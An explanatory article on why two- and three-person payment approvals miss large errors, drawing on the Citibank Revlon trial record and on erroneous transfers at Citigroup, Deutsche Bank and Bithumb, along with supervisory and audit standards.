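# Why maker-checker and four-eyes approvals fail to stop large erroneous payments

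## How maker-checker approval works and what it is meant to catch

Maker-checker approval is a banking rule that stops employees from sending money alone. One person, the maker, enters a payment into the bank's system. A second person, the checker, verifies the entry, and the system holds the payment until the checker agrees. Banks also call this four-eyes approval because two people must handle the payment. For large sums, many banks add a third person, the approver, who gives final authorisation, and call it six-eyes approval. Armstrong Teasdale's *Multimillion-Dollar Mistake*, a law firm's note on Citibank's mistaken payment of 2020, describes the same three roles and reports that nobody in them caught the error.

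Similar approvals are also used outside banks. AI agents are AI systems that take actions such as running commands or starting payments, and their users often have to approve an action before the agent carries it out. In both settings, requiring approval is easy, but whether the approver catches a mistake depends on the kind of mistake and on what the approver can see.

### One payment, from instruction to reconciliation

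Suppose a Dutch shipyard invoices a shipping company in Hamburg €12.4 million for a refit, and the company has already paid a €400,000 deposit. The company's treasurer asks the bank to pay the attached invoice, less the deposit, on 3 March. The correct payment is €12 million.

The maker, typically a clerk in the payments department, receives the letter and the invoice and uses them to fill in a form with the amount, the currency, the shipyard's account number and the date. The form may also have other settings, some of which determine whether the money leaves the bank or only moves between accounts inside it. Filling in the form takes some interpretation, and here the maker has to do a subtraction that the treasurer left undone.

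The checker then opens the entry from a queue. The system compares user names, so the maker cannot open it there under the same login. The checker sees the form already filled in, with the documents attached, and must compare the two and either approve the entry or send it back.

At €12 million, the payment probably exceeds the limit above which this bank requires an approver, often a manager. Like the checker, the approver sees the form the maker has already completed, or a summary of it, and also sees that two colleagues have accepted it. A careful approver opens the letter and redoes the subtraction, but a hurried one can approve the payment without opening anything.

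Once the approver agrees, software sends the payment message to the network without anyone looking at it again. Correcting an error before approval takes a few minutes. After the payment is sent, the bank has to ask the recipient to return the money and may have to go to court.

In reconciliation the next day, another employee compares the money that moved with the money the bank expected to move, and queries any difference. This employee works from account statements instead of a payment form, so may notice something that all three reviewers missed. Citibank's error came to light the day after the payment, according to *When Six Eyes Just Aren't Enough*, an account by another law firm, Cadwalader. Reconciliation comes too late to stop the payment, though it can start the recovery early. It can also miss an error if the bank draws up its list of expected payments from the maker's entry, because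 a wrong payment will then match the list.

### Fraud control and error control

Banks separate these duties to guard against both fraud and error. A clerk who could both enter and release payments could send the €12 million to a relative, or to the wrong shipyard by mistake. The separation works differently against each risk.

Maker-checker approval protects against a dishonest maker largely by deterrence. To steal, the maker has to recruit or deceive a colleague, and either risks exposure. Even a mediocre checker is some deterrent, because the maker cannot be sure which entries will be checked properly. The most important conditions are that the two people have separate logins and no common interest in the theft.

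The prospect of being checked cannot deter an honest mistake, because a maker who has typed an extra zero does not know it. Protection depends entirely on the checker noticing the error, which takes attention, access to the right documents and a correct understanding of the screen. Two clerks who learned the system from the same trainer may be fully separate for the purposes of fraud control and still share any misunderstandings the trainer passed on.

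So evidence that dual approval prevents theft by employees would not show that it prevents mistakes, or vice versa. A checker who catches every typing error may still approve a payment requested in a forged letter from an outside fraudster, because the maker's entry will match the letter.

### What there is to notice

Payment errors fall into a few recurring kinds. The shipyard payment could go wrong in each of these ways:

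| Error | What happens | Does the entry differ from the treasurer's letter? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong amount | The maker types €120 million | Yes |
| Wrong unit or currency | The maker enters 12 million US dollars | Yes, in the currency field, while the figure looks right |
| Wrong account | The maker picks another shipyard with a similar name | Yes, unless the letter itself carries the wrong account number |
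| Duplicate | The treasurer sends the letter twice and two makers each enter it | No; each entry matches its own copy |
| Gross instead of net | The maker pays the invoice total of €12.4 million | Yes, but the entry agrees with the invoice |
| Internal entry sent out as cash | The bank means to set the €12 million aside in an internal account until 3 March, and the system pays it out at once | Amount and payee may both look right; the fault is in a setting |

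A checker who carefully compares the form with the letter has a fair chance of catching a mistyped amount. That comparison won't reveal a duplicate, because the earlier payment appears in a list that the checker may have no reason to open. To catch an internal entry that would go out as cash, the checker has to know what the software will do with the settings on the screen. Cadwalader describes a system of this kind at Citibank, which sent every payment as an external wire unless someone overrode the default.

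A slip is a correct intention carried out wrongly, as when a clerk means to refund a customer €900 but types €9,000. The clerk would recognise the error at once if asked, as would anyone who compared the entry with the customer's letter. A shared misreading is a false belief about a screen, field or rule that the maker and all the reviewers hold. Suppose a refund form has a tick-box marked "internal" that only adds a label to a monthly report, but everyone in the office believes that ticking it keeps the €900 inside the bank until the customer confirms an account number. The maker ticks the box, the checker sees the tick and approves the entry, and the money goes out. Nobody has been careless, and a third reviewer from the same office would also approve the entry because it is what they all intended. In the Citibank case, according to the court's findings in JD Supra's *Too Complex to Succeed*,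 all three employees wrongly believed that setting a single field would keep the principal of a loan from going out.

It also matters whether the reviewer sees the earlier person's entry or verdict before deciding. In a blind check, the reviewer sees neither. For the €900 refund, the checker would receive only the customer's letter and type the amount and account number into an empty form, and the system would compare the two versions. Punched-card offices worked this way decades ago, with a second operator rekeying the same record on a machine that compared the keystrokes with the holes already in the card. In a non-blind check, the checker opens the maker's form, sees €9,000 already in the amount field, and decides whether it is right. The maker-checker sequence for the shipyard payment is non-blind from the second step onwards, although some payment systems make the checker retype the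 amount.

Safety specialists make the same distinction in other words. *Checking, checks, second checks, double checks and independent checks*, a guide from the human-factors consultancy Human Reliability, contrasts an independent check with a "primed" one, in which the first person gives the expected answer along with the request. A nurse who asks a colleague to confirm that a syringe holds 5 mg of morphine has primed the colleague. The guide also uses "dependency" for checkers' habit of relying on each other to have done the job properly. For payments, dependence has a broader meaning here, the degree to which one reviewer's miss makes the next reviewer's miss more likely. The greater the dependence, the less a second check adds. Dependence can arise from trust, from a screen that shows the expected answer or from a shared misreading.

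A blind check catches only some errors. If the checker retypes the refund from the letter without seeing the maker's entry, a typing slip will usually show up, because two people seldom hit the same wrong key. But if the checker shares the maker's mistaken reason for ticking the "internal" box, both will tick it and the system will report that their entries agree.

### What supervisors require

Banking supervisors require separate duties in fairly general terms. *Operational risk* (2026) contains the international principles of the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors, which national authorities draw on. The principles date from 2003 and were updated in 2011 and again in the committee's *Revisions to the principles for the sound management of operational risk* (2021). The current wording calls for "appropriate segregation of duties" and defines dual controls as a process in which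 two or more separate entities, usually persons, act together to protect a sensitive function or sensitive information. The committee says that without such controls or other countermeasures, conflicting duties may lead to "concealment of losses, errors or other inappropriate actions".

That list includes errors only as things that somebody conceals, and concealing an error means knowing about it, so the list is mainly about dishonest employees. The committee adds further controls, including clear approval processes, monitoring of limits, regular reconciliation of transactions and accounts, and staff absences of at least two consecutive weeks. The rule on absences makes most sense against fraud, since a person who is away cannot keep up a cover story. Reconciliation helps against both fraud and error. The paragraphs on these controls do not set an amount above which a payment needs a second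 or third person, so the bank has to choose one.

Germany has more detailed rules in BaFin's *Mindestanforderungen an das Risikomanagement* (2026), the financial supervisor's minimum requirements for risk management (MaRisk). The current version dates from 30 June 2026, and Speer's (2026) covering letter gives institutions until 1 January 2027 to meet any new requirements. MaRisk does not cover the large banks that the European Central Bank supervises directly, though Regulation Tomorrow's *BaFin's 9th revision of the MaRisk* (2026) notes that some of them may continue applying parts of it voluntarily.

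In MaRisk, BaFin sets several rules to address conflicts of interest. Different employees must carry out tasks that are incompatible with one another. For payments, BaFin requires a form of four-eyes approval in which trading staff may hold signing powers over payment accounts only jointly with staff from a unit independent of trading. BaFin also requires a suitable transition period when someone moves from trading into a control function, and traders must normally hand their positions to a colleague for at least ten consecutive trading days a year, with no access during that time.

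Some of BaFin's other trading rules are better suited to catching honest mistakes. A bank must confirm its trades promptly and monitor whether the other party's confirmation arrives directly in the settlement department, which is separate from the trading desk. The other party writes that confirmation from its own records, so it can expose an error that everyone inside the bank has accepted. Banks may skip this exchange of confirmations if a system automatically matches the two sides' data and executes the trade only when the data agree. Staff must also check whether any departure from the standard payment route was agreed, and a unit independent of trading must take the lead in resolving discrepancies without delay. These rules cover trades, not a customer's payment to a shipyard, but they show that a supervisor can ask for a second source of information as well as a second person.

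### What a signature proves

After a payment goes through, the bank has a record that a checker and an approver accepted it. Auditors have had to judge how much a similar record is worth when managers sign off reviews of a company's accounts. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States, addressed this in its Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11 in October 2013. The Center for Audit Quality (CAQ), a body for American audit firms, summarised the alert in *Select Auditing Considerations for the 2013 Audit Cycle* (2013). According to that summary, verifying that someone signed off a review provides "little or no evidence by itself" that the review was effective.

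The auditor has to find out what information the reviewer used, how large a difference had to be before the reviewer looked into it, and how the reviewer resolved the differences found. The auditor also has to consider the reviewer's competence and authority. According to the CAQ, an auditor may not infer that a control works merely because other audit tests found no misstatements. Similarly, a bank that has approved 10,000 payments without incident does not know its reviewers' detection rate, the share of real errors they would stop, because there may have been hardly any errors to find.

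The standard now in force, the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, ranks the ways of testing a control by the evidence they ordinarily produce. Asking staff about the control ranks lowest and is never sufficient alone. Watching them perform it is better, inspecting the documents is better still, and the strongest test is re-performance, in which the auditor carries out the control again. For the shipyard payment, the auditor would work out from the treasurer's letter what the form should contain and compare that with what the checker approved. The PCAOB allows a control to count as effective even if it sometimes deviates from its design. According to the CAQ's account of the alert, some management reviews are precise enough to prevent or detect material misstatements in time.

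Auditors still fail to test review and approval controls properly. The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) lists mistakes that its inspectors frequently observe, including audit teams not evaluating the specific steps a reviewer took to judge the assumptions behind a valuation. Particularly at smaller companies, teams failed to test for the basic risk that one person could prepare and post an accounting entry without approval or other oversight. In another example, the team did not consider whether a reviewer with incomplete information could have caught a material error.

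## The Citibank trial record: three approvers and one misread screen

On 11 August 2020, Citibank meant to send about $7.8 million of interest to the lenders of Revlon, a cosmetics company, but also sent them about $894 million of principal. The error is unusually well documented because the bank sued to get the money back, and staff who had handled the payment gave evidence at a trial that December. Judge Jesse Furman, of the federal district court in New York, published his findings of fact in February 2021. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *Citibank v. Brigade Capital Management* (2022) repeats those findings nearly verbatim and notes that the great majority of the facts were not in dispute.

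### Why staff entered the loan as repaid

Revlon had borrowed $1.8 billion in 2016 and was not due to repay it until September 2023. Citibank was the loan's administrative agent, so it collected Revlon's payments and passed them on to the lenders. In August 2020 five of those lenders, all managed by the investment firm Angelo Gordon, were swapping their share of this loan for a share of a newer one. In such a swap, called a roll-up, the lender gets cash only for the accrued interest and receives notes under the new loan instead of getting its principal back. For administrative convenience, Revlon decided to pay accrued interest to all the lenders on the day of the swap, including those who were not swapping and had no payment due.

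Citibank therefore had little cash to pay out. But it also had to take the five lenders out of the old loan and rebuild it with those who remained, and Flexcube, its loan software, had no straightforward way to do that. Furman found that the easiest way, and perhaps the only one, was to enter the whole loan as if Revlon were paying it off. That entry made Flexcube pay the accrued interest to every lender and also created a repayment of the entire principal, which nobody intended and Revlon had not funded.

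To stop that repayment, staff had to direct the principal to a "wash account", an internal Citibank account for entries with no cash behind them. The books would then show the old loan as repaid while the money stayed in the bank, and staff could set the loan up again with a slightly smaller balance.

Because of the workaround, a repayment of $894 million looked normal in the entry. A reviewer who finds €120 million on a form for a €12 million shipyard bill has an obvious reason to stop. Here the figure was correct and only its destination was wrong. Each lender received the principal and interest it was owed, which Flexcube had calculated to the penny.

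### Three fields and one belief

Flexcube sent every payment out as a wire by default. To override this, an employee opened a menu, ticked the relevant boxes and typed an account number beside each. Under Citibank's Fund Sighting Manual, staff had to set three fields, FRONT, FUND and PRINCIPAL, to the wash account to keep principal inside the bank. The maker, the checker and the approver all believed that setting PRINCIPAL alone was enough.

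The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's commentary, *Citibank's $900 Million Black Swan*, describes the screen as the maker left it. The PRINCIPAL field pointed to an internal ledger account, beside an option to overwrite the default settlement instruction. Anyone who wanted to keep the principal in the bank and had not read the manual would think this setting kept it there. The names FRONT and FUND don't suggest that those fields also determine where the principal goes.

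### The evening of 11 August

The maker was Santhosh Kuppusamy Ravi and the checker was Arokia Raj. Both worked for Wipro, an Indian technology firm, in a team that handled only Citibank's business and used Citibank email addresses. Raj, a team manager, assigned Ravi the task and later checked his work. The approver was Vincent Fratta, a senior Citibank manager in Delaware. Fratta had run the group since 2012, according to the Asia Insurance Post's report of the trial's first day.

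At about 4 p.m. the team learned that the roll-up would close that day or the next, and received an instruction to pay the principal to the wash account. Revlon's money for the interest arrived at 4.54 p.m., and the team was told to proceed. Ravi built the entry between 5.15 and 5.45. He set PRINCIPAL to the wash account and did not change FRONT or FUND. At about 5.30 the team sent the lenders notices of the interest each would receive, which did not mention any principal.

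At 5.45 Ravi emailed Raj for approval. He summarised the entry as principal to the wash account and interest to "DDA", a demand deposit account, meaning the interest would go to the lenders. Raj reviewed the transaction and came to the same conclusion. He then wrote to Fratta: "NOTE: Principal set to Wash and Interest Notice released to Investors." Fratta replied: "Looks good, please proceed. Principal is going to wash."

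The wording of those two emails differs slightly. Raj described a setting, correctly as far as the PRINCIPAL field went, while Fratta was wrong about where the money would go.

During the last steps of the release, Raj saw the warning "Account used is Wire Account and Funds will be sent out of the bank" and a prompt to confirm that he wanted to continue. The warning did not show the amount or whether the funds were the interest, the principal or both. Raj wanted the interest to leave the bank, so he clicked "YES". Fratta, the most senior of the three, had no part in answering the warning because he had already given his approval.

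Shortly after 6 p.m. Raj emailed the team to confirm that the principal was set to wash and the interest paid. At 6.53 Ravi sent him the supporting documents the procedure required, including the approval emails, a record of the interest money received from Revlon, and screenshots from Flexcube. Under the heading "Amount Paid", the screenshots listed both $7.8 million of interest and $894 million of principal. Ravi saw nothing wrong because he took the second figure to be the principal arriving in the wash account, which he would have expected to see if his belief about the fields had been correct.

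### The next morning

Raj found the error himself. At about 9 a.m. on 12 August he began his routine reconciliation, using an application that listed differences between the previous day's credits and debits. He soon found surprisingly large discrepancies and realised that the principal had gone to the lenders. At 9.37 he wrote to Fratta that "Principal was set to wash and only Interest was set to DDA", but that the funds seemed to have gone out. He asked whether to raise it with the technology staff.

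Fratta first responded in a chat at 9.51, writing "Oh my". He asked whether the wires had gone to all the lenders and how large the overpayment was, and suggested a "tech issue". At 10.26 he emailed the technology support group, attaching screenshots that in his view showed "boxes checked appropriately for the principal components". He forwarded the email to his team under the subject line "Urgent Wash Account Does not Work", and warned them that Flexcube would send their payments out of the bank. Ravi sent technology support a similar complaint at 10.46, with his own screenshots.

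Fratta learned over the course of the day that the software had worked as configured. Just before 2 p.m. he told colleagues that a "processing error" had sent $893,944,008.52 to 315 lenders, and about half an hour later Citibank began asking for the money back. Lenders returned about $385 million, but ten fund managers refused to return roughly $500 million more. The managers won at trial but lost on appeal in 2022. According to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*, they settled with the bank that December.

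### Why all three approved it

Furman found that all three approvers misread the screen in the same way, and their emails from the time fit that finding. When Fratta and Ravi sent their screenshots to technology support the next morning, they knew that nearly $900 million had gone to the wrong place and had every reason to check the settings closely, yet they still read the screen as correct. If careless reviewing had been the main cause, this second, more anxious look should have exposed the two empty fields. Vincent Farrell, Fratta's supervisor, also told the court that this was a processing error and not a "fat-finger mistake", the bankers' term for pressing the wrong key.

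How the three came to share the belief is less clear. In its account of the facts, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit does not describe their training or say how many earlier roll-ups the team had entered correctly or incorrectly.

Bloomberg's Jenny Surane reported in August 2020 that an internal Citibank review had blamed the misreading on the people operating the old software by hand. *Why Citi's $500M Mistake Is Really A Design Debt Interest Payment*, a commentary from the research firm Forrester, objects that when three experienced employees expect software to do one thing and it does another, the design is defective and caused the human error. Both explanations fit the facts. The manual was right, and a reviewer who had compared it with the screen would have caught the mistake. But the design explanation is more useful for judging the approval rule, because it implies that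 a fourth reviewer from the same team or a blind check by Raj probably wouldn't have stopped the payment.

There is good evidence, though not proof, that the reviewers relied on each other's summaries. Raj and Fratta each received the earlier reviewer's conclusion in the email requesting approval, so neither check was blind, and Fratta's reply closely follows Raj's wording. But Furman found that Raj did review the transaction, and Fratta wrote the next morning that the details on the screens had led the team to its belief. Since each of them already misunderstood the field, each could have reached the same conclusion without any email. The summaries may also have made it less likely that anyone would open the manual, but the trial evidence cannot separate that effect from the misreading.

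Another possible explanation is social loafing, in which people make less effort when they share responsibility for a task. Fratta's short reply is consistent with this, but he could also have looked carefully and misunderstood the screen. No finding establishes that any of the three tried less hard because two others were involved.

The case also doesn't show how well the same people caught ordinary mistakes. The court had no reason to count the entries that Raj or Fratta had sent back for correction on other days. According to Cadwalader's summary of the judgment, no witness on either side could remember a bank accidentally wiring the exact amounts owed on loans. Six-eyes approval may have been stopping such errors, or staff may rarely have made them.

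The warning was weak because it would have appeared on a correct payment too. The interest was supposed to leave the bank by wire, so a maker who had set all three fields properly would have triggered the same message. Suppose that one roll-up in 10,000 contains an error of this kind. If the warning appears whether the entry is right or wrong, the chance of an error after seeing it is still 1 in 10,000. Raj's "YES" was a sensible answer, because he did want funds to leave the bank. If the message had shown that about $902 million was about to leave, it would have contradicted what he expected, and he would very probably have stopped.

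Staff may also have been used to clicking through such messages. The vast majority of wires sent through Flexcube were meant for outside parties, and Fratta said in a declaration that the bank could process hundreds a day. If the message appeared for most of them, employees would have answered "YES" routinely. That is a reasonable guess, but the court made no finding about how often Raj had seen the message.

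### Whether workload played a part

There is little evidence about the team's workload. Fratta oversaw six Citibank employees in Delaware and nine Wipro employees in India, the Asia Insurance Post reported. His figure of hundreds of wires a day refers to what the bank could process and doesn't show how many his team handled on 11 August. The timing suggests some haste. Ravi asked for approval at 5.45 and Raj confirmed the payment shortly after 6, so two reviews, an exchange of emails and the final release took little more than a quarter of an hour. The team had also received the interest money late in the day, for a transaction Revlon had dated 11 August.

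The hour may also have mattered. Raj was working from India, and if the court's times are US Eastern, he was checking the entry at about 3:15 a.m. local time. But he may have been used to working nights, and no finding connects the mistake with tiredness. Surane reported that Citibank's internal review also concluded that employees working remotely during the pandemic was not the problem.

The belief that PRINCIPAL was the only field that mattered is enough to explain the approvals. A rested reviewer with an hour to spare would have approved the same entry if they had believed the same thing. More time would have helped only if someone had used it to consult the manual.

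### Which check would have caught it

Raj's two checks of the transaction come close to an experiment, because he held the same false belief both times but looked at different information. On the evening of 11 August he examined the settings and saw no error. The next morning he examined the movement of cash and found the error within about 37 minutes, though he still repeated the false belief in the email reporting the loss. Reconciliation showed him how much money had left the bank, and he could see that it was far too much without understanding FRONT, FUND or PRINCIPAL.

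The same comparison could have caught the error before Citibank released the wires. Revlon had sent about $7.8 million, enough to cover the interest, but the wires waiting to go out totaled about $902 million, more than 100 times as much. The rest was coming from Citibank's own funds, which nobody had agreed to lend. An employee who knew nothing about Flexcube could have compared the two amounts and asked where the extra money was coming from.

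The check, however, would have had to compare Revlon's money with the total of the wires that would leave the bank after Flexcube had applied its settings, not with the amounts in the entry. Staff entered every roll-up of this kind as a full repayment, so even a correct entry would have included $894 million of principal that Revlon had not supplied. A check against the entry would have raised an alarm each time, and staff would soon have learned to dismiss it.

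Citibank could also have checked the outgoing wires against the notices to lenders, which Ravi's team had prepared that afternoon. The notices listed only interest, so their total could not have matched the wires. Early the next morning, an administrator for funds managed by HPS Investment Partners, one of the firms that received the money, noticed the discrepancy and emailed HPS, surprised that the principal had been repaid in full when Citibank's notice had not mentioned it.

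Both comparisons used records that existed on the evening of 11 August, and the record of Revlon's interest payment was in the package that Ravi sent to Raj at 6.53. By then the wires had gone, and someone who believed that the principal had stayed in the bank could not tell from the amounts on the screenshots whether the money was in the wash account or the lenders' accounts. Citibank announced afterwards that it had added "significant, additional controls" until it could replace Flexcube with Loan IQ, the software that most other big banks used for their loans. It did not specify in its statement whether those controls included comparing cash in with cash out before release.

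## Other large payment errors and the checks they passed

The Revlon payment was for the right amount but went to the wrong destination. In most of the other large errors that have become public, the amount was wrong, sometimes absurdly so, which a second person should have found easier to spot. No court examined these errors, and most of the detail comes from journalists' anonymous sources and short statements by the banks.

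### Citigroup's two errors of April 2024

In April 2024 Citigroup, Citibank's parent company, credited a customer's account with $81 trillion when it meant to send $280. Gandel and Franklin (2025), in *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in 'near miss'*, trace the mistake to a back-up screen that the bank rarely used. In mid-March a filter for possible sanctions violations had blocked four transactions, totaling $280, on their way to the customer's escrow account in Brazil. The payment soon passed the sanctions check but stayed stuck in the system, so the technology team told a payments employee to enter the transactions by hand on the back-up screen. The amount field was pre-filled with 15 zeros, which the employee should have deleted but didn't.

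A second official, assigned to check the transaction before the bank processed it at the start of the next business day, also missed the error. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances and caught the error 90 minutes after the payment posted. Citigroup reversed the payment several hours later.

This was a slip, since nobody thought the customer was owed $81 trillion, and comparing the entry with the original request should have exposed it. Gandel and Franklin don't say what the second official looked at, or whether the original request was on the screen. They don't give the four separate amounts either, so it is unclear how leftover zeros turned $280 into a figure beginning with 81. The screen may have misled the checker as well as the maker. If an empty amount field is a row of zeros, someone who seldom used the screen could have taken the extra zeros for padding.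 The checker may also have approved the payment without reading the amount.

Citigroup told Lake (2025), in *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning*, that a payment of this size "could not actually have been executed" and that other controls would have stopped any money leaving the bank. That is believable, because the entry only moved money between two of the bank's own ledger accounts and the sum was far beyond its means. It is less reassuring about smaller errors, because Citigroup could afford to pay out $280 million by mistake. The bank also confirmed to Estrada (2025), in *Citi's $81 trillion mixup underscores the risks of manual processes*, that someone had made a manual error, but not the dollar amount.

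Earlier that month, an employee in Citigroup's wealth-management business pasted an account number into the field for the dollar amount, creating a transfer of about $6 billion, more than a thousand times the intended sum (Gillespie, 2025, *Citi's wealth unit reports $6B near miss*). The bank detected the error on the next business day, and the transfer was again between internal accounts. Gillespie does not mention a second reviewer, so it is unclear whether the payment needed one. If the account number also appeared in its own field, anyone reading the form would have seen the same digits twice.

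Citigroup later set up a companywide tool to help vet unusually large payments, and fully automated the process behind the $81 trillion error.

### Deutsche Bank, 2014 to 2018

Deutsche Bank made three mistaken payments of several billion within about four years. In March 2014 it sent €21 billion to the Australian financial group Macquarie as collateral, money that one party to a trade hands over as security for what it may come to owe. According to Bloomberg's *Another Deutsche Bank Error Revealed*, someone made an error using a collateral management system, and a control that required at least two people to check transactions of a certain size also failed. Bloomberg's source did not specify whether a second person missed the error, approved the payment without looking, or never received it. The bank quickly identified the mistake and got its money back.

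After an internal audit, Deutsche Bank added a safeguard that staff called the "bear trap", which required closer scrutiny of every payment over a certain size.

In June 2015, a junior member of Deutsche Bank's foreign-exchange sales team mistakenly paid a US hedge fund $6 billion while his manager was on holiday, as Arnold and Martin reported for the Financial Times. Banks usually offset a hedge fund's trades against each other during the day and pay only the difference at the close. If a bank owes a fund $6 billion on some trades and the fund owes the bank $5.9 billion on others, the bank should pay $100 million. The employee processed the gross figure instead of the net one. Deutsche Bank recovered the money the next day.

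The bank's rules required another person to review every trade before processing. Arnold and Martin ask why that review did not catch the error, but neither they nor Bloomberg answer the question. The manager was absent, so perhaps nobody did the review. Or a stand-in may have compared the $6 billion with the fund's trades and found that it matched, as a gross figure would. It is unclear from either account who noticed the mistake or whether the bear trap applied to this payment.

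In March 2018, while making a routine daily adjustment to its collateral, Deutsche Bank sent €28 billion to Eurex Clearing, a clearing house that guarantees traders get paid if the other side defaults. The bank's chief executive, Christian Sewing, later told shareholders that the payment had been entered in euros instead of yen. If the currency was the only mistake, the intended payment was worth roughly €215 million at the exchange rate of the time.

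Bloomberg's *Deutsche Bank Flub Said to Briefly Send Away $35 Billion* cites a source who said the bear trap should have stopped this payment, but it does not mention a human reviewer. The bank's statement, quoted in Beswick (2018), *Deutsche Bank accidently makes €28 billion transfer*, says the error was discovered "within a matter of minutes" but not who discovered it. It may have been Eurex, the recipient. Hadfield (2018), in *Deutsche Bank's $35 Billion Error Boosted Eurex's Coffers by 55%*, cites a person familiar with the matter who said that Eurex spotted the payment and returned €24 billion within minutes and the rest after Easter. The transfer would have been hard to overlook because, as Hadfield's title indicates, it increased the collateral Eurex held for the entire market by more than half.

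### Bithumb, where one approval was enough

By contrast, an erroneous payout at Bithumb, South Korea's second-largest cryptocurrency exchange, went through without a second approval. On the evening of 6 February 2026, the exchange was handing out promotional prizes totalling 620,000 won, about $426, to 249 customers. An employee entered the unit as bitcoin, so the exchange credited 620,000 bitcoin, worth more than $40 billion, or an average of nearly 2,500 bitcoin per prizewinner. Kim (2026) reported for Reuters that this was about 15 times all the bitcoin Bithumb held. The exchange could credit coins it did not have because the payout changed balances only in its own ledger, not on the blockchain.

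Asia Business Daily's *Bithumb's Mistaken Bitcoin Payout Sparks Controversy Over 'Book Entry' Trades* attributes the payout to a single approval with no second level. Kim's *Bithumb 'ghost coin' incident happened two more times* (2026) reports that an employee at assistant-manager level gave that approval. Bithumb's chief executive, Lee Jae-won, told a parliamentary committee that the company had left out an existing multi-approval system while upgrading its software, according to Financial News' *'60 Trillion Won Ghost Coin Scandal' Exposes Lax Oversight by Financial Regulators* (2026). Lee also said that Bithumb's policy of checking payouts against its actual holdings had failed, and that its balance updates lagged by about 24 hours.

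The Bank of Korea, the central bank, published its analysis in April. According to Asia Business Daily's *Bithumb Bitcoin Mistaken Payment Incident*, the bank named the wrong unit as the primary cause and the absence of internal controls as the "core reason". Employees could make payouts without a supervisor's approval or a check by the internal monitoring department, and Bithumb compared its ledger with its actual bitcoin only once a day. Bithumb took 20 minutes to notice the error and another 20 to respond. The fraud detection system did not work properly, and an employee discovered the error while looking at a test account that was part of the promotion.

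By then some customers had sold 1,788 of the bitcoin, and the price on the exchange had fallen from about 98 million won to 81 million. Other users lost around 1 billion won through panic selling and forced sales. Bithumb has paid about 2.5 billion won in compensation, according to *Bithumb's bitcoin payout blunder results in $1.6 mil. compensation* (Lee, 2026).

The Financial Supervisory Service, which inspects Korean financial firms, examined Bithumb from 10 February to 6 March and found deficiencies in its internal controls. The Financial Services Commission, which sets policy, announced this and the results of inspections at all five major exchanges in *Real-Time Balance Reconciliation and Enhanced Internal Control Required for Virtual Asset Exchanges* (2026). Three of the five reconciled their ledgers only every 24 hours, and most had inadequate controls over payouts that staff entered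 by hand. The two authorities had looked into Bithumb six times between 2021 and 2025 without identifying the problem.

The commission's remedy includes more human approval. A third party must cross-check each payment as staff enter it, and larger payments will need additional authorisations. The commission is also requiring software that blocks any payout whose unit or quantity differs from the plan, reconciliation every five minutes, and an automatic halt to trading when the ledger and the holdings diverge widely. By October all five exchanges were reconciling at least every five minutes (임, 2026, *'비트코인 오지급' 막는다…5대 거래소 잔고대사 모두 '5분 이내'로 축소*). Customers had sold Bithumb's bitcoin within minutes, and the head of the Financial Supervisory Service had told parliament in February that even five minutes was very long.

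A second approver would have had a good chance of stopping this payout. Anyone who knew that the promotion offered small cash prizes could have seen that bitcoin was the wrong unit, even without special knowledge of the software. But this was far from certain, since Citigroup's second official approved $81 trillion. Citigroup's error did less damage than Bithumb's because the money stayed in internal accounts, not because a second person had approved it. Bithumb's customers could immediately sell the bitcoin they received.

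### Complete forms and impossible amounts

As far as the published accounts show, every required field in these entries contained the right kind of value. An account number is made of digits, like an amount, and bitcoin is a valid unit at a cryptocurrency exchange. A reviewer who checked only that the form was complete would have approved all of the entries. None of the accounts establishes that the reviewers worked this way, but it is hard to imagine anyone asking whether $81 trillion was a sensible payment and then approving it, unless the checker's screen displayed the amount misleadingly.

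To judge whether an amount makes sense, a reviewer needs something to compare it with, and for the most extreme errors a very rough figure would be enough. Citigroup's entry was about 540 times the bank's stock-market value of around $150 billion, and Deutsche Bank's transfer to Eurex was larger than Deutsche Bank's market value of about €24 billion. Bithumb's staff needed to know only roughly how much bitcoin the exchange held. A reviewer or software could make any of these comparisons without a supporting document.

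Such rough comparisons don't help when the wrong amount is plausible. A large bank might well owe a hedge fund $6 billion, so to catch the error, the reviewer of the 2015 payment would have needed to know the net figure, or at least that the payment was supposed to be net. The Revlon wires also looked wrong only when compared with the much smaller sum that Revlon had sent.

The bear trap shows why banks should not rely on size alone. A rule that flags large payments gives reviewers a reason to look harder, but not the amount they should expect to see. At a bank that regularly moves billions in collateral, many payments over the limit will be correct. The accounts of the 2018 error do not describe the extra scrutiny, so it is impossible to tell whether someone examined the €28 billion payment and accepted it or the safeguard never flagged it.

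### What case reports cannot show

Set side by side, the approval chains have a large gap in the middle.

| Error | Was a second person required? | What did that person look at? | Who found the error, and how fast? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citigroup, $81 trillion, 2024 | Yes | Not reported | An employee, from account balances, 90 minutes after posting |
| Citigroup, $6 billion, 2024 | Not reported | Not reported | Finder not reported; next business day |
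| Deutsche Bank, €21 billion, 2014 | Yes, above a certain size | Not reported | Finder not reported; "quickly" |
| Deutsche Bank, $6 billion, 2015 | Yes | Not reported | Finder not reported; money back the next day |
| Deutsche Bank, €28 billion, 2018 | Not reported | Not reported | Reportedly Eurex, the recipient, within minutes |
| Bithumb, 620,000 bitcoin, 2026 | No, after the software upgrade | There was no second person | An employee checking a test account, after 20 minutes |

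The third column is needed to distinguish a reviewer who misread the screen from one who never looked at it, and the two failures need different remedies. Only the Revlon trial produced that information.

A bigger difficulty is that these errors became public because the checks missed them. When a checker notices an extra zero and sends the form back, the maker corrects it and newspapers have nothing to report. Suppose reviewers at two banks each let ten large errors through in a year, but reviewers at the first bank stopped another ten while those at the second stopped 990. Their detection rates would be 50% and 99%, but journalists could write the same ten stories about each bank, and a reader would think the reviewers equally bad.

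Many of the errors that get through also stay private. Bloomberg reported Deutsche Bank's 2014 payment four years later, after the 2018 transfer had drawn attention to the bank's controls, and the $81 trillion credit became public after about ten months. Gandel and Franklin note that US banks do not have to report near misses to regulators, so there is no comprehensive public data for the industry. Former regulators and bank risk managers told them that near misses above $1 billion were unusual. Two people familiar with Deutsche Bank's 2015 error told Arnold and Martin that such mistakes were surprisingly common but rarely so large. Both accounts are informed impressions rather than counts.

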